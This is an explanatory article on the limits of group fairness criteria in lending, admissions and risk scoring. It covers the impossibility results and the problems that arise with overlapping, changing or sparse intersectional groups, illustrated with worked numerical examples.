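# Limits of group fairness criteria when group membership overlaps, changes or responds to decisions

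## What do group fairness criteria assume about groups?

A group fairness criterion requires some statistic of a decision rule to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups of people. The statistic may be the share of each group that the rule selects, the rate at which it makes mistakes about the group's members, or how often its favourable decisions turn out to be right. Researchers and auditors apply such criteria to lending, hiring, university admissions and the release of defendants before trial. They usually compare racial groups, men and women, or age bands.

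The idea is older than machine learning. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they could not all hold at once. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts this history. The dispute reopened in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants by their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a high-risk label nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that the label meant the same thing in both groups, since about the same share of people labelled high-risk in each group went on to reoffend. Both findings were correct, and a simpler example from lending shows how this can happen.

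### A lending example

A bank receives 2,000 loan applications, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. It cannot know which applicants would repay, so it uses a statistical model to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying from facts such as income and credit history. A decision rule is a function that turns what the bank knows about an applicant into a decision to grant or refuse the loan. The simplest kind, as Baumann (2025) describes it in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, grants a loan to every applicant whose estimate exceeds the same threshold.

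The protected attribute is the characteristic that sorts applicants into groups A and B. In US credit law, the protected attributes include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance, according to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, point out that group fairness concerns the results a rule produces for each group, whether or not the model took group membership as an input. Someone must still be able to observe group membership to compare those results.

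Suppose that 500 applicants in group A (50%) and 200 in group B (20%) would repay. These percentages are the groups' base rates. Suppose also that the bank's rule gives the following results.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Would repay and get the loan | 400 | 160 |
| Would default and get the loan | 100 | 40 |
| Loans granted | 500 | 200 |

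The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people who get the loan among those who would repay. It is 80% in both groups (400 of 500 in group A and 160 of 200 in group B). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share who get the loan among those who would default. It is 20% in group A (100 of 500) and 5% in group B (40 of 800). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of borrowers who repay. It is also 80% in both groups (400 of 500 in group A and 160 of 200 in group B).

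A real bank sees repayment only for the loans it granted. It could calculate this table's PPV from its own records, but it would have to estimate the base rate, the TPR and the FPR.

### Three criteria

The formulas below use the notation of *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018). Y is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would default, and D is 1 for a granted loan and 0 for a refusal. G is the applicant's group, and P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that someone in group A gets the loan.

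Demographic parity requires the rule to select each group at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The bank fails this test because it lends to 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Group B's rate is two-fifths of group A's, so the bank also fails a common looser version, the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which requires the lowest group's selection rate to be at least four-fifths of the highest group's.

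Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, make two objections to demographic parity. First, a bank could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it lent to the same percentage of each. Second, a bank that foresaw every default and lent only to people who would repay would still violate it whenever repayment rates differ between groups. To lend to half of group B, the bank in the example would have to make at least 300 loans that end in default. An advantage of demographic parity is that it needs no data on outcomes, which can themselves be skewed. Mitchell and colleagues give the case of immigrant communities that have historically borrowed through informal channels, so their repayments don't appear in formal banks' records.

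Error-rate balance, which Hardt and colleagues call equalised odds, requires each group to have the same TPR and the same FPR:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The bank's rule gives the groups equal TPRs but unequal FPRs. It therefore fails equalized odds but satisfies equal opportunity, a weaker criterion from the same paper that covers only the people who would repay.

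Predictive parity requires that people who get a favourable decision be equally likely to be truly qualified, whatever their group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

The rule passes, with a PPV of 80% in both groups.

Mitchell and colleagues connect error-rate balance to the applicant's point of view and predictive parity to the lender's. Error-rate balance compares people who would behave alike, as an applicant who would have repaid is likely to do when refused. Predictive parity compares people who received the same decision, which is all the lender knows at the time. Baumann and Heitz treat the choice of criterion as a moral one about what entitles somebody to the benefit. Demographic parity follows if nobody has a better claim to a loan than anyone else, and error-rate balance follows if the claim comes from being someone who would repay.

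The choice of criterion also affects the lender's profit. Hardt and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and modelled a lender who makes money on a loan when the chance of default is below 18%. A single cut-off for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but among people who would not have defaulted, Black people found it much harder to qualify than white or Asian people. Equal opportunity earned 92.8% of the maximum, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

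None of these criteria is a test of legality under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US credit statute. According to *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regulation applying the Act, the Act does not provide for an "effects test". A gap between groups' results is therefore not enough by itself to show discrimination.

### Why error-rate balance and predictive parity conflict

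The three rates in the table depend on each other and on the base rate. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The rule grants loans to p × TPR × N people who would repay. By the definition of PPV, every borrower who repays comes with (1 − PPV) / PPV borrowers who default. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people who would default gives the false positive rate:

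FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × TPR

This equation is central to the argument of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017). If two groups share the same PPV and TPR, the last two factors are equal and only p / (1 − p) can differ. With PPV and TPR both at 0.8, a base rate of 50% gives an FPR of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, and a base rate of 20% gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. Once the bank fixed PPV and TPR, the base rates determined the gap in FPR.

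The lender could close the gap by lending more freely in group B. To reach an FPR of 20% there while keeping the TPR at 80%, it would lend to 160 people who would repay and 160 who would default. The PPV in group B would drop to 50%, meaning half of its borrowers would repay, compared with 80% in the other group.

Under the equation, the criteria do not conflict when groups have equal base rates. They also do not conflict if a rule never lends to a defaulter, because PPV is then 1 and the FPR is zero in every group. A rule that approves nobody who would repay also avoids the conflict, but it has no practical use.

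In the COMPAS dispute, a "positive" decision is a high-risk label, which harms the person who receives it, but the arithmetic is the same. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. At those base rates, a tool with equal PPV and equal TPR would have an FPR about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The gap ProPublica reported was wider because COMPAS also had a higher TPR for Black defendants. Northpointe defended predictive parity and ProPublica asked for error-rate balance, but no imperfect tool of this kind could have satisfied both criteria.

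Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores rather than yes-or-no predictions. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 repay. The average score of people who would repay should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who would default. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

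A short version of the proof uses only averages. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If s is the average score of repayers and t is that of defaulters, both shared across groups, then p = p × s + (1 − p) × t for each group. For the bank this gives 0.5 = 0.5s + 0.5t and 0.2 = 0.2s + 0.8t, and the only solution is s = 1 and t = 0. Prediction must therefore be perfect, with a score of 1 for everyone who would repay and 0 for everyone who would default. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

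Demographic parity has the same problem. The selection rate equals p × TPR / PPV, so groups with equal TPR and PPV get loans in proportion to their base rates, and the bank's selection rates of 50% and 20% could not have been equal. Smola and Smola state the general result for scores, which is that when base rates differ, no useful score except a perfect one can satisfy any two of the three notions in their full form. The full form compares whole distributions of scores rather than results at one cut-off.

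### Four assumptions about groups

These results all concern what a rule does to groups that already exist. In the formulas, each person has one recorded value of G, which stays fixed while the rule operates. The definition in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) likewise compares "predefined demographic groups". This approach rests on four assumptions that authors usually leave unstated.

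Group fairness criteria usually assume that each person belongs to exactly one group, so the groups form a partition. Kleinberg and colleagues build this into their model, in which every person belongs to group 1 or group 2. They remark that the definitions extend easily to more groups, but the groups still form a partition if each person is in only one. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, observe that most fairness measures handle only one protected attribute, usually with two values. Chouldechova's COMPAS analysis kept only African-American and Caucasian defendants, who made up 85% of the people in the data. But a 65-year-old woman applying for a mortgage belongs to two groups, women and older applicants, and she may tick two races on the form.

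Group fairness criteria compare groups as recorded, and assume that the records are correct and undisputed. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*, a US mortgage lender must ask applicants for their ethnicity, race and sex. If applicants decline to answer, the lender must note these, as far as possible, from "visual observation or surname". A woman who took her husband's surname may therefore be recorded under his ethnicity. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, object more broadly that the field treats race as a fixed attribute of a person when it is a social construct with several dimensions.

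Group fairness criteria assume that membership does not change. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025), a paper on how protected attributes differ, notes that gender can change over time, age will, and race can depend on context, so researchers may have to collect group labels again. US mortgage lenders do not have to collect this information again when they refinance their own loans, if they obtained it the first time. A borrower who applies at 61 and refinances at 62 with the same income and debts has joined the group that US rules protect from worse treatment than younger applicants in credit scoring.

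Group fairness criteria assume that neither membership nor behaviour responds to the decision rule. But an applicant who hears that a lender rewards low card balances may pay off a card before applying, and one who fears that a box on the form will count against them may leave it blank. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the usual evaluations judge all decisions as a batch, and so leave out what people do after they learn how the rule works. The impossibility proofs also leave this out, because they take each group's base rate as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) shows that the conflict between error-rate balance and predictive parity can disappear when behaviour responds.

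## How can a rule be fair to each group and unfair to people in two of them?

A bank can compare its approval rates by sex and by race. Each applicant belongs to one group in each comparison, so the groups by sex overlap the groups by race. A rule can pass both comparisons and still refuse everyone with certain combinations of sex and race.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 250 in each combination of sex and race. The rule approves every Black man and every white woman and refuses everyone else.

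| Approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 250 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| White | 0 of 250 | 250 of 250 | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Both races | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The rule satisfies demographic parity by sex and by race, yet no Black woman or white man gets a loan. If half the people in each combination of sex and race would repay, the rule also satisfies error-rate balance and predictive parity, because the TPR, FPR and PPV are 50% for each sex and each race.

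The example comes from Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, who named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. The problem can arise without intent, and similar violations appeared when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. They propose requiring parity across a large collection of groups defined by combinations of protected attributes, such as Black women over 60. The collection cannot include every set of people, since any rule that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it misjudged.

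### From intersections to whole groups

Each cell of the table is a combination of one value for every attribute, such as Black women. Cells do not overlap, and each larger group is a union of cells, so the approval rate for women is an average of the rates for Black women and white women, weighted by the number of women in each cell. If every cell has an approval rate between 45% and 55%, so does every group made from them. The same holds for the TPR, weighted by the number of people who would repay, and for the PPV, weighted by the number of borrowers.

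Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020), in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, prove that fairness on the intersections limits how unfair a rule can be to the overlapping groups. The result holds for a broad class of fairness measures, those for which a mixture of groups never scores worse than the worst group in it. They also show that the reverse does not hold. In the bank's table, for example, every row and column averages 50%, although the cells are at 0% and 100%.

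This suggests that an auditor should check the cells and need not check the larger groups separately, but there are so many cells that this is difficult.

### How the cells multiply

With n yes-or-no attributes there are 2n single-attribute groups but 2^n cells. Yang and colleagues also count groups that leave some attributes open, such as women over 60 of any race. Each attribute can then take either value or stay open, which makes 3^n groups in total. Ten attributes give 20 single-attribute groups, 1,024 cells and 59,049 groups in total.

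Real attributes often have more than two values. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) work out a plausible count for a European audit in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. They assume three yes-or-no attributes, a gender attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. Without counting age, that makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 cells. An audit with 10,000 records would average fewer than four people per cell.

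Observed rates in such small cells are unreliable. If a rule approves each person in a cell with a probability of 50% and the audit includes 20 of them, the observed rate will often fall anywhere between about 32% and 68% by chance. With one person in the cell, the observed rate must be 0% or 100%. The doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* argues that a fixed threshold for gaps therefore raises false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. It proposes different kinds of statistical test for large and small groups, with a "no-power zone" where there is too little data to reveal unfairness.

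Sparse data also make it hard to infer fairness for whole groups from fairness in each cell. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines a dataset of 1,994 US communities with 18 yes-or-no attributes covering race, income by race, language and immigration. Only 1,180 of the 262,144 possible cells contain any records, and 1,175 of those hold at most 1% of the data each. The averaging argument works only if every cell has nearly the same rate, and nobody can establish that from one or two records. An algorithm that equalises the cells in its training data may not equalise them for new people. Skipping the tiny cells leaves their members unprotected, and together those members may make up much of a large group.

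Kim and colleagues tested this by training a version of their algorithm that constrained cells but not single-attribute groups. Gaps between the single-attribute groups could then widen even when the cells passed. This experiment does not isolate the effect of sparse data, because their score for cells multiplies each gap by the cell's share of the records, so tiny cells hardly affect the score. In a more direct comparison by cell size, their training reliably reduced the gaps on new data for large cells but not for small ones. They recommend constraining single-attribute groups, pairs of attributes and every cell above a minimum size. Their bound on the estimation error grows only slowly with the number of groups on the list and depends mainly on the size of the smallest group.

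### Why auditing every subgroup is hard

Even with plenty of data, an auditor still has to find the mistreated group among all the candidates. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is as hard as a known problem in learning theory.

The connection appears when we try to guess the bank's decisions from sex and race alone. Half of all applicants get a loan, so a coin flip is right half the time. Guessing "refused" for Black women and "approved" for everyone else is right for 750 of the 1,000 applicants. This guess does better because the bank treats Black women so differently from the average applicant. In general, let γ be a group's share of the population times the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate. Kearns and colleagues show that if a rule approves half of all applicants, any group gives a guess that is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ.

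The converse also holds. If some description of people by their protected attributes predicts the decisions correctly with probability 1/2 + γ, then either the people who fit it or the people who don't form a group whose share times gap is at least γ/2. Finding a mistreated group is therefore equivalent, up to constant factors, to finding a predictor that beats chance.

The prediction task, called weak agnostic learning, is to find a predictor of a given form that beats chance whenever one exists, without assuming that any predictor of that form fits the data well. This is computationally hard even for simple forms, such as "Black and female and over 60" or a weighted points score with a cut-off. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can audit every dataset for such groups in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows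 no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

This result describes the worst case. The equivalence holds for each dataset separately, so an ordinary method such as logistic regression can audit a rule wherever it predicts the rule's decisions well. Kearns and colleagues used such methods to train classifiers with approximately equal false positive rates across groups defined by 18 attributes. But when such a method finds no mistreated group, one may still exist. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) note in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* that essentially all work on remedying subgroup discrimination assumes access to a procedure that solves the auditing problem, although nobody knows an efficient one. Efficient learning algorithms exist for points-score groups when the data follow a bell curve or a similar smooth distribution, but yes-or-no attributes such as sex do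 not follow such distributions.

### Weighting by group size

Researchers have responded to small groups in several ways. Kearns and colleagues set a tolerance γ and require, for every group g in the collection:

P(g) × |P(D = 1 | g) − P(D = 1)| ≤ γ

P(g) is the group's share of the population, and the second factor is the gap between the group's approval rate and the overall rate. For Black women in the example, the product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the rule fails if the tolerance is below 0.125. Another version compares false positive rates instead and replaces P(g) with the share of people who are in the group and would default.

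The weighting lets an auditor use the whole sample. The product equals the difference between P(D = 1 and g) and P(g) × P(D = 1), and an auditor can estimate each of those probabilities from all the records, but can estimate the group's own approval rate only from its members' records.

The weighting also weakens protection for small groups. Suppose a bank approves half of its 10,000 applicants, but only 5 of the 50 people in one cell. The cell's share of applicants, 0.005, multiplied by the gap in approval rates, 0.4, is 0.002, which passes at a tolerance of 0.01. The bank could refuse all 50 and still pass. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that a gap cannot exceed 1, so a group whose share of the population is below the tolerance has essentially no protection. They argue that a fairness standard should not be lower for groups that have historically faced discrimination, and many of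 those groups are small.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, had made a similar objection. In their example, a rule gives a favourable decision to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half the population, the product of its population share and the gap between its rate and the overall rate is 0.175. If it is 1% of the population, the product is about 0.007, though the rule treats each person as before. Foulds and colleagues accept that someone who cares about the population's total welfare could defend this result.

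Himmelreich and colleagues also object that the weighting can penalise an auditor for collecting data. In their example, a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the records. Multiplying the accuracy gap by the group's share gives 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.007. If the auditor collects more records until the group makes up 20% of the data, the product becomes 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14 (their paper prints 0.014). The model passed at a tolerance of 0.05 and now fails, although the model itself has not changed. The example keeps overall accuracy at 85%, but the new records would lower it to about 72%, and the product would then be about 0.11, which still fails. An auditor could avoid this objection by taking the group's share from a census instead of from the audit data, since the definition refers to the population, but a group that really is small would still get little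 weight.

With size weighting, a rule can also pass on every cell and fail on a larger group. Kim and colleagues describe four cells of ten people each, with approval rates of 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%. Each cell's share of the population multiplied by its gap from the overall approval rate is 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.1. The two cells with low rates together form a single-attribute group, for which the product is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. An audit of the cells alone at a tolerance of 0.1 would therefore pass a rule that approves one half of the population at nine times the rate of the other. The weighting causes this problem, since the cells are all the same size, although Kim and colleagues present it as a problem of sparse data. An auditor who uses size weighting has to check the larger groups as well.

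### Bounding the ratio between cells

Foulds and colleagues drop the weights and compare ratios. Their criterion, differential fairness, requires for every pair of cells s and t, and for each decision d:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(D = d | s) / P(D = d | t) ≤ e^ε

An ε of 0 means that every cell has the same rates. The four-fifths rule corresponds to an ε of 0.2231, because e^(−0.2231) is 0.8, but differential fairness applies the limit to refusals as well as approvals. Cell size does not affect ε. For the bank that approved 5 of 50 people in one cell and half of applicants overall, some other cell must have an approval rate above 50%, so ε is at least 1.6. In the four-cell example, no finite ε is large enough, because the rate in two cells is zero.

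A group's rate lies between the highest and lowest rates of its cells, so a limit on the ratio between any two cells' rates also holds for groups defined by one attribute or any combination of attributes. Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical university admissions, using numbers from a study of kidney stone treatments.

| Admitted | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
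| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) | 315 of 357 (88%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 247 of 343 (72%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) | 562 of 700 (80%) |

Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race but the lower rate overall, a reversal called Simpson's paradox. This happens because three-quarters of gender A's applicants belong to race 2, which has lower admission rates. The value of ε is 0.233 for gender alone, 0.867 for race alone and 1.511 for the four combinations of gender and race.

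All three values come from refusals. The university refused 31% of gender B applicants of race 2 and 7% of gender A applicants of race 1, a ratio of about 4.5, while their admission rates differ by a ratio of only 1.35. The measure is therefore very sensitive to rare outcomes, and in a small cell a few people can change it a lot. If the university had refused eight of the 87 gender A applicants of race 1 instead of six, ε would have fallen from 1.51 to 1.22.

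Without the weights, an auditor needs enough data in every cell. Foulds and colleagues suggest a version that adds a small constant to the counts, so that a cell with no approvals does not get a rate of zero. The estimate then depends on the constant. If a cell contains only one applicant, who was refused, its estimated approval rate is 33% with a constant of 1 and 8% with a constant of 0.1. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, note that with many protected attributes the constant determines the result, and the measure becomes uninformative.

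Foulds and colleagues also trained classifiers to meet the criterion. On US census data, aiming for the four-fifths level reduced accuracy from 83.9% to 82.3%. ε fell from 1.65 to 0.38 when measured on the model's predicted probabilities, but only from 2.12 to 1.68 on its yes-or-no decisions. An ε of 1.68 still allows one cell's rate to be more than five times another's.

### Testing whether each group is served well enough

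Himmelreich and colleagues replace the comparison between groups with a minimum standard. Let m(G) be the model's accuracy for group G, or any other statistic for which higher is better, and let n be the number of records for that group. Their "pessimist's" test passes a model at level c if, for every group:

m(G) − 1.64 × √(m(G) × (1 − m(G)) / n) ≥ c

The optimist's test has a plus sign where the pessimist's has a minus. The pessimist treats the model as unfair until the data show that its performance is at least c for every group, while the optimist treats it as fair until the data show that its performance is below c for some group. If a model is right for 20 of 25 people in a group, the pessimist's lower limit on its accuracy is 67% and the optimist's upper limit is 93%. With 2,500 people and the same accuracy, the limits are 79% and 81%.

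The required level is the same for every group, whatever its share of the population. A bank could require an approval rate of at least 30% in every group. The cell with 5 approvals among 50 applicants would then fail both tests, because even the optimist's limit is 17%.

More data make the pessimist's test easier to pass by narrowing the margin, whereas a developer can pass the optimist's test by having too few records to prove anything. To check how these incentives work in practice, Himmelreich and colleagues trained models on growing samples from 18 benchmark datasets. Both measures tended to rise as the samples grew, because the models improved too, so the optimist's test did not discourage data collection.

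A minimum standard allows unequal accuracy. If the required level is 70%, a model that is 95% accurate for men and 75% accurate for women passes, which will not satisfy someone who thinks the gap itself is unfair. The tests can also mislead. If the model served all 2,592 cells exactly at the required level and each test had a 5% chance of error, about 130 cells would fail the optimist's test by chance. The formula is also unreliable for the smallest groups. If a group has two people and the model is right about both, the margin is zero and the pessimist certifies 100% accuracy. Himmelreich and colleagues offer their simple tests as illustrations and say they need extending to handle many overlapping groups.

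### Searching 56 million subgroups

Němeček and colleagues keep the size weighting and improve the search with mixed-integer optimisation, a technique for problems that include yes-or-no choices, such as whether a group's description mentions age. The software can rule out many combinations at once without checking each one and, given enough time, can prove that it has found the worst-treated group.

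When each group's gap in approval rate is weighted by the group's size, the group with the largest gap is the one whose share differs most between the people a rule approves and the people it refuses. In the four-cell example, Black women make up none of the approved applicants and half of the refused ones.

The researchers used five datasets of Californians from the 2018 US census survey, with between 4 and 12 protected attributes. The number of possible subgroups ranged from 1,229 to 56,008,799, or about 400 for every person in the data in the largest case. They compared their method with GerryFair, the algorithm of Kearns and colleagues, on groups defined by a points score. Their method consistently found groups with notably larger weighted gaps, even when limited to five minutes. An auditor who relied on GerryFair could therefore approve a rule whose gaps exceed the tolerance.

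The same search makes training practical. Němeček and colleagues trained a classifier, looked for a group whose weighted gap in false positive rates was above the tolerance, added a constraint for that group and trained again. They never needed constraints for more than 47 groups. The constrained classifiers were modestly less accurate than unconstrained ones, in some cases negligibly so. On new data, the weighted gap was usually above the tolerance, but mostly by less than half the tolerance.

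The objection to size weighting remains even with a better search. In most of these experiments the tolerance was 0.01 and the training set had 10,000 records, so a group with fewer than 100 people whose true outcome was negative could not violate the constraint, whatever its false positive rate. Němeček and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of technical approach is inadequate for dealing with intersectional bias because it neglects small groups, but see merit in checking every group that the data allow.

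## Can one rule serve every overlapping group well?

Instead of equalising error rates across groups, a school, bank or hospital can try to judge each group as accurately as possible, even if some groups remain harder to judge than others. Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, favour this aim where a wrong "yes" harms the person who gets it. A student who struggles in an honours class may damage their academic record, and a borrower who cannot repay a microloan may end up worse off. In medicine, equalising error rates could be absurd, because a hospital with too little data on a minority could do it by deliberately treating the majority worse.

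Blum and Lykouris call a rule unfair to a group if some other available rule would do significantly better on that group's members. This standard ignores how other groups fare.

The standard is easy to meet when nobody belongs to two groups, because the institution can apply each group's best rule to that group. But a person in two groups gets only one decision, and the two groups' best rules may give different ones. The institution could train a separate rule for every combination of memberships, which *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) describes as a simpler approach, but the number of combinations grows quickly and many would contain too few records to learn from.

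### Two groups that cannot both have their best rule

Blum and Lykouris prove that one rule sometimes cannot serve two groups well, even with unlimited data. In a version of their example, a school chooses students for an honours class. Groups A and B have 100 students each, and 20 students belong to both.

| | Only in A | In both | Only in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Would succeed | 80 | 10 | 0 |
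| Would fail | 0 | 10 | 80 |

The school has no information that distinguishes the ten shared students who would succeed from the ten who would fail. For each group, the measure of a rule is the average of its FPR and its false negative rate (FNR), the share of students rejected among those who would succeed.

For group A, the best rule admits the 80 unshared students and rejects the 20 shared ones. It wrongly rejects 10 of the 90 students who would succeed and admits nobody who would fail, so the FNR is 1/9, the FPR is 0 and their average is 1/18, or about 6%. For group B, the best rule rejects the 80 unshared students and admits the 20 shared ones. It admits 10 of the 90 students who would fail and rejects nobody who would succeed, so the FPR is 1/9, the FNR is 0 and their average is again 1/18.

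The school must choose one policy for the shared students. If it admits each of them with probability q, the averages are:

Group A: (q + (1 − q)/9) / 2 = (1 + 8q) / 18

Group B: ((1 − q) + q/9) / 2 = (9 − 8q) / 18

The two averages always add up to 10/18. Admitting half of the shared students gives each group an average of 5/18, or about 28%, and any other choice helps one group as much as it hurts the other. At least one group therefore does five or more times worse than it would under its own best rule. Mistakes about the unshared students would only raise the averages.

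The conflict arises because the same mistake changes the error rates by different amounts in each group. Only ten students in group A would fail, so admitting one of them adds 1/10 to the group's FPR, while rejecting one of the 90 who would succeed adds 1/90 to its FNR. One wrong admission in group A therefore counts as much as nine wrong rejections, and the reverse holds in group B. Blum and Lykouris show that the conflict remains when error is measured by any weighted sum of the two rates with fixed positive weights, or by the larger of the two rates.

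The error rate, the share of all decisions that are wrong, avoids the conflict. Any policy is wrong about half of the shared students on average, so each group has 10 errors among 100 students. A wrong admission and a wrong rejection count equally within any group, so if a shared student has a 70% chance of succeeding, admitting her is the better choice for every group she belongs to, whatever the groups' sizes. A school that knew every student's chance of success could use one rule to give every group its lowest possible error rate.

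Even with this agreement, the school could reject everyone in group B, including all ten students who would succeed, and the group's error rate would still be the lowest possible, 10%.

### Which measures allow one rule for every group

A loss function scores a rule's results on a population, with lower scores being better. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, call a loss function compatible if a single rule can score as close as we like to each group's best candidate rule on that group. This must hold for every population, every collection of groups and every list of candidate rules.

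Blum and Lykouris had shown that any loss that averages a separate penalty for each person is compatible. Rothblum and Yona prove more generally that a loss is compatible exactly when the best prediction for each person depends only on that person's features and their chance of the outcome. Their proof assumes that the loss has a single best prediction for a population of one person, as most losses of practical interest do.

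To minimize the error rate, the school should admit every student whose chance of success is above 50%, so it needs to know only that chance. To minimize the average of the false positive and false negative rates, it also needs to know what share of the group would succeed, so the best cut-off differs between groups A and B.

The condition is necessary because no rule can serve every possible group if the best rule for a whole population differs from the one that makes the best prediction for each person separately. If each person counts as a group, the one-person groups determine every prediction, and the resulting rule is not the best for the population, which is also a group. Conversely, if a person's best prediction depends only on their features and chance, the same prediction is best in every group they belong to.

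Measures other than FPR and FNR can also fail. Rothblum and Yona give an example with a loss that combines errors and a penalty for treating similar people differently. Eight people belong only to group S and should be refused, one belongs only to group T and should be approved, and one belongs to both and should be approved. Under the similarity measure, the shared person is identical to the eight. If the penalty is heavy enough, group S has the lowest loss when everyone in it is refused. Group T has the lowest loss when everyone in it is approved, so no decision about the shared person minimizes the loss for both groups.

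Rothblum and Yona also give a learning algorithm for compatible losses that can be estimated reliably from a sample. The number of records it requires grows with the logarithm of the product of the number of groups and the number of candidate rules. With a million candidate rules, going from 1,024 groups to 59,049 raises that logarithm by less than a fifth. The number of records is also inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group covered, so a guarantee for groups as small as 1% of the population requires ten times as much data as one for groups no smaller than 10%.

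The strength of the guarantee depends on the choice of groups and candidate rules. Rothblum and Yona warn that a decision-maker who wanted to discriminate could delete the features that identify a group, or include only candidate rules that work badly for that group.

### Combining rules with sleeping experts

Blum and Lykouris use an older method from machine learning to build a single policy from many rules. The method calls each candidate rule an expert, and an expert "sleeps" when a decision is outside its remit. For a bank, it works as follows:

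1. The bank attaches each candidate rule to a group. A rule for everyone is active for every applicant, and a rule for women over 60 is active only when the applicant is a woman over 60.
2. When an applicant arrives, the algorithm chooses one of the active rules at random, favouring those with higher weights, and follows it.
3. Once the outcome is known, the algorithm calculates each active rule's regret, which is the algorithm's expected loss minus the rule's loss. A positive regret means that the rule did better than the algorithm.
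4. The algorithm adds the regrets to running totals and updates the weights. The totals of sleeping rules stay the same.

AdaNormalHedge, the version Blum and Lykouris analyse, calculates the weight w from a rule's total regret R and the sum C of its regrets with their signs ignored:

Φ(R, C) = exp(max(0, R)² / (3C))

w = ½ × (Φ(R + 1, C + 1) − Φ(R − 1, C + 1))

Suppose two rules are active for the first applicant. Both start with R = 0 and C = 0, so each has weight 0.198 and the algorithm follows each with probability 50%. If one rule is right and the other wrong, the algorithm's expected loss is 0.5. The right rule then has regret 0.5 and weight 0.324, and the wrong rule has regret −0.5 and weight 0.029. The next time these are the only two active rules, the algorithm has a 92% probability of following the rule that was right.

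The algorithm makes at most about √(T × log N) more errors on a group than the best rule attached to that group, where T is the number of group members seen so far and N is the total number of rules. This holds for all groups at once, even if applicants arrive in the worst possible order. With 1,000 rules, and ignoring a constant factor, a group of 10,000 could have an error rate 2.6 percentage points above that of its best rule. For a group of 100, the margin would be 26 points, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

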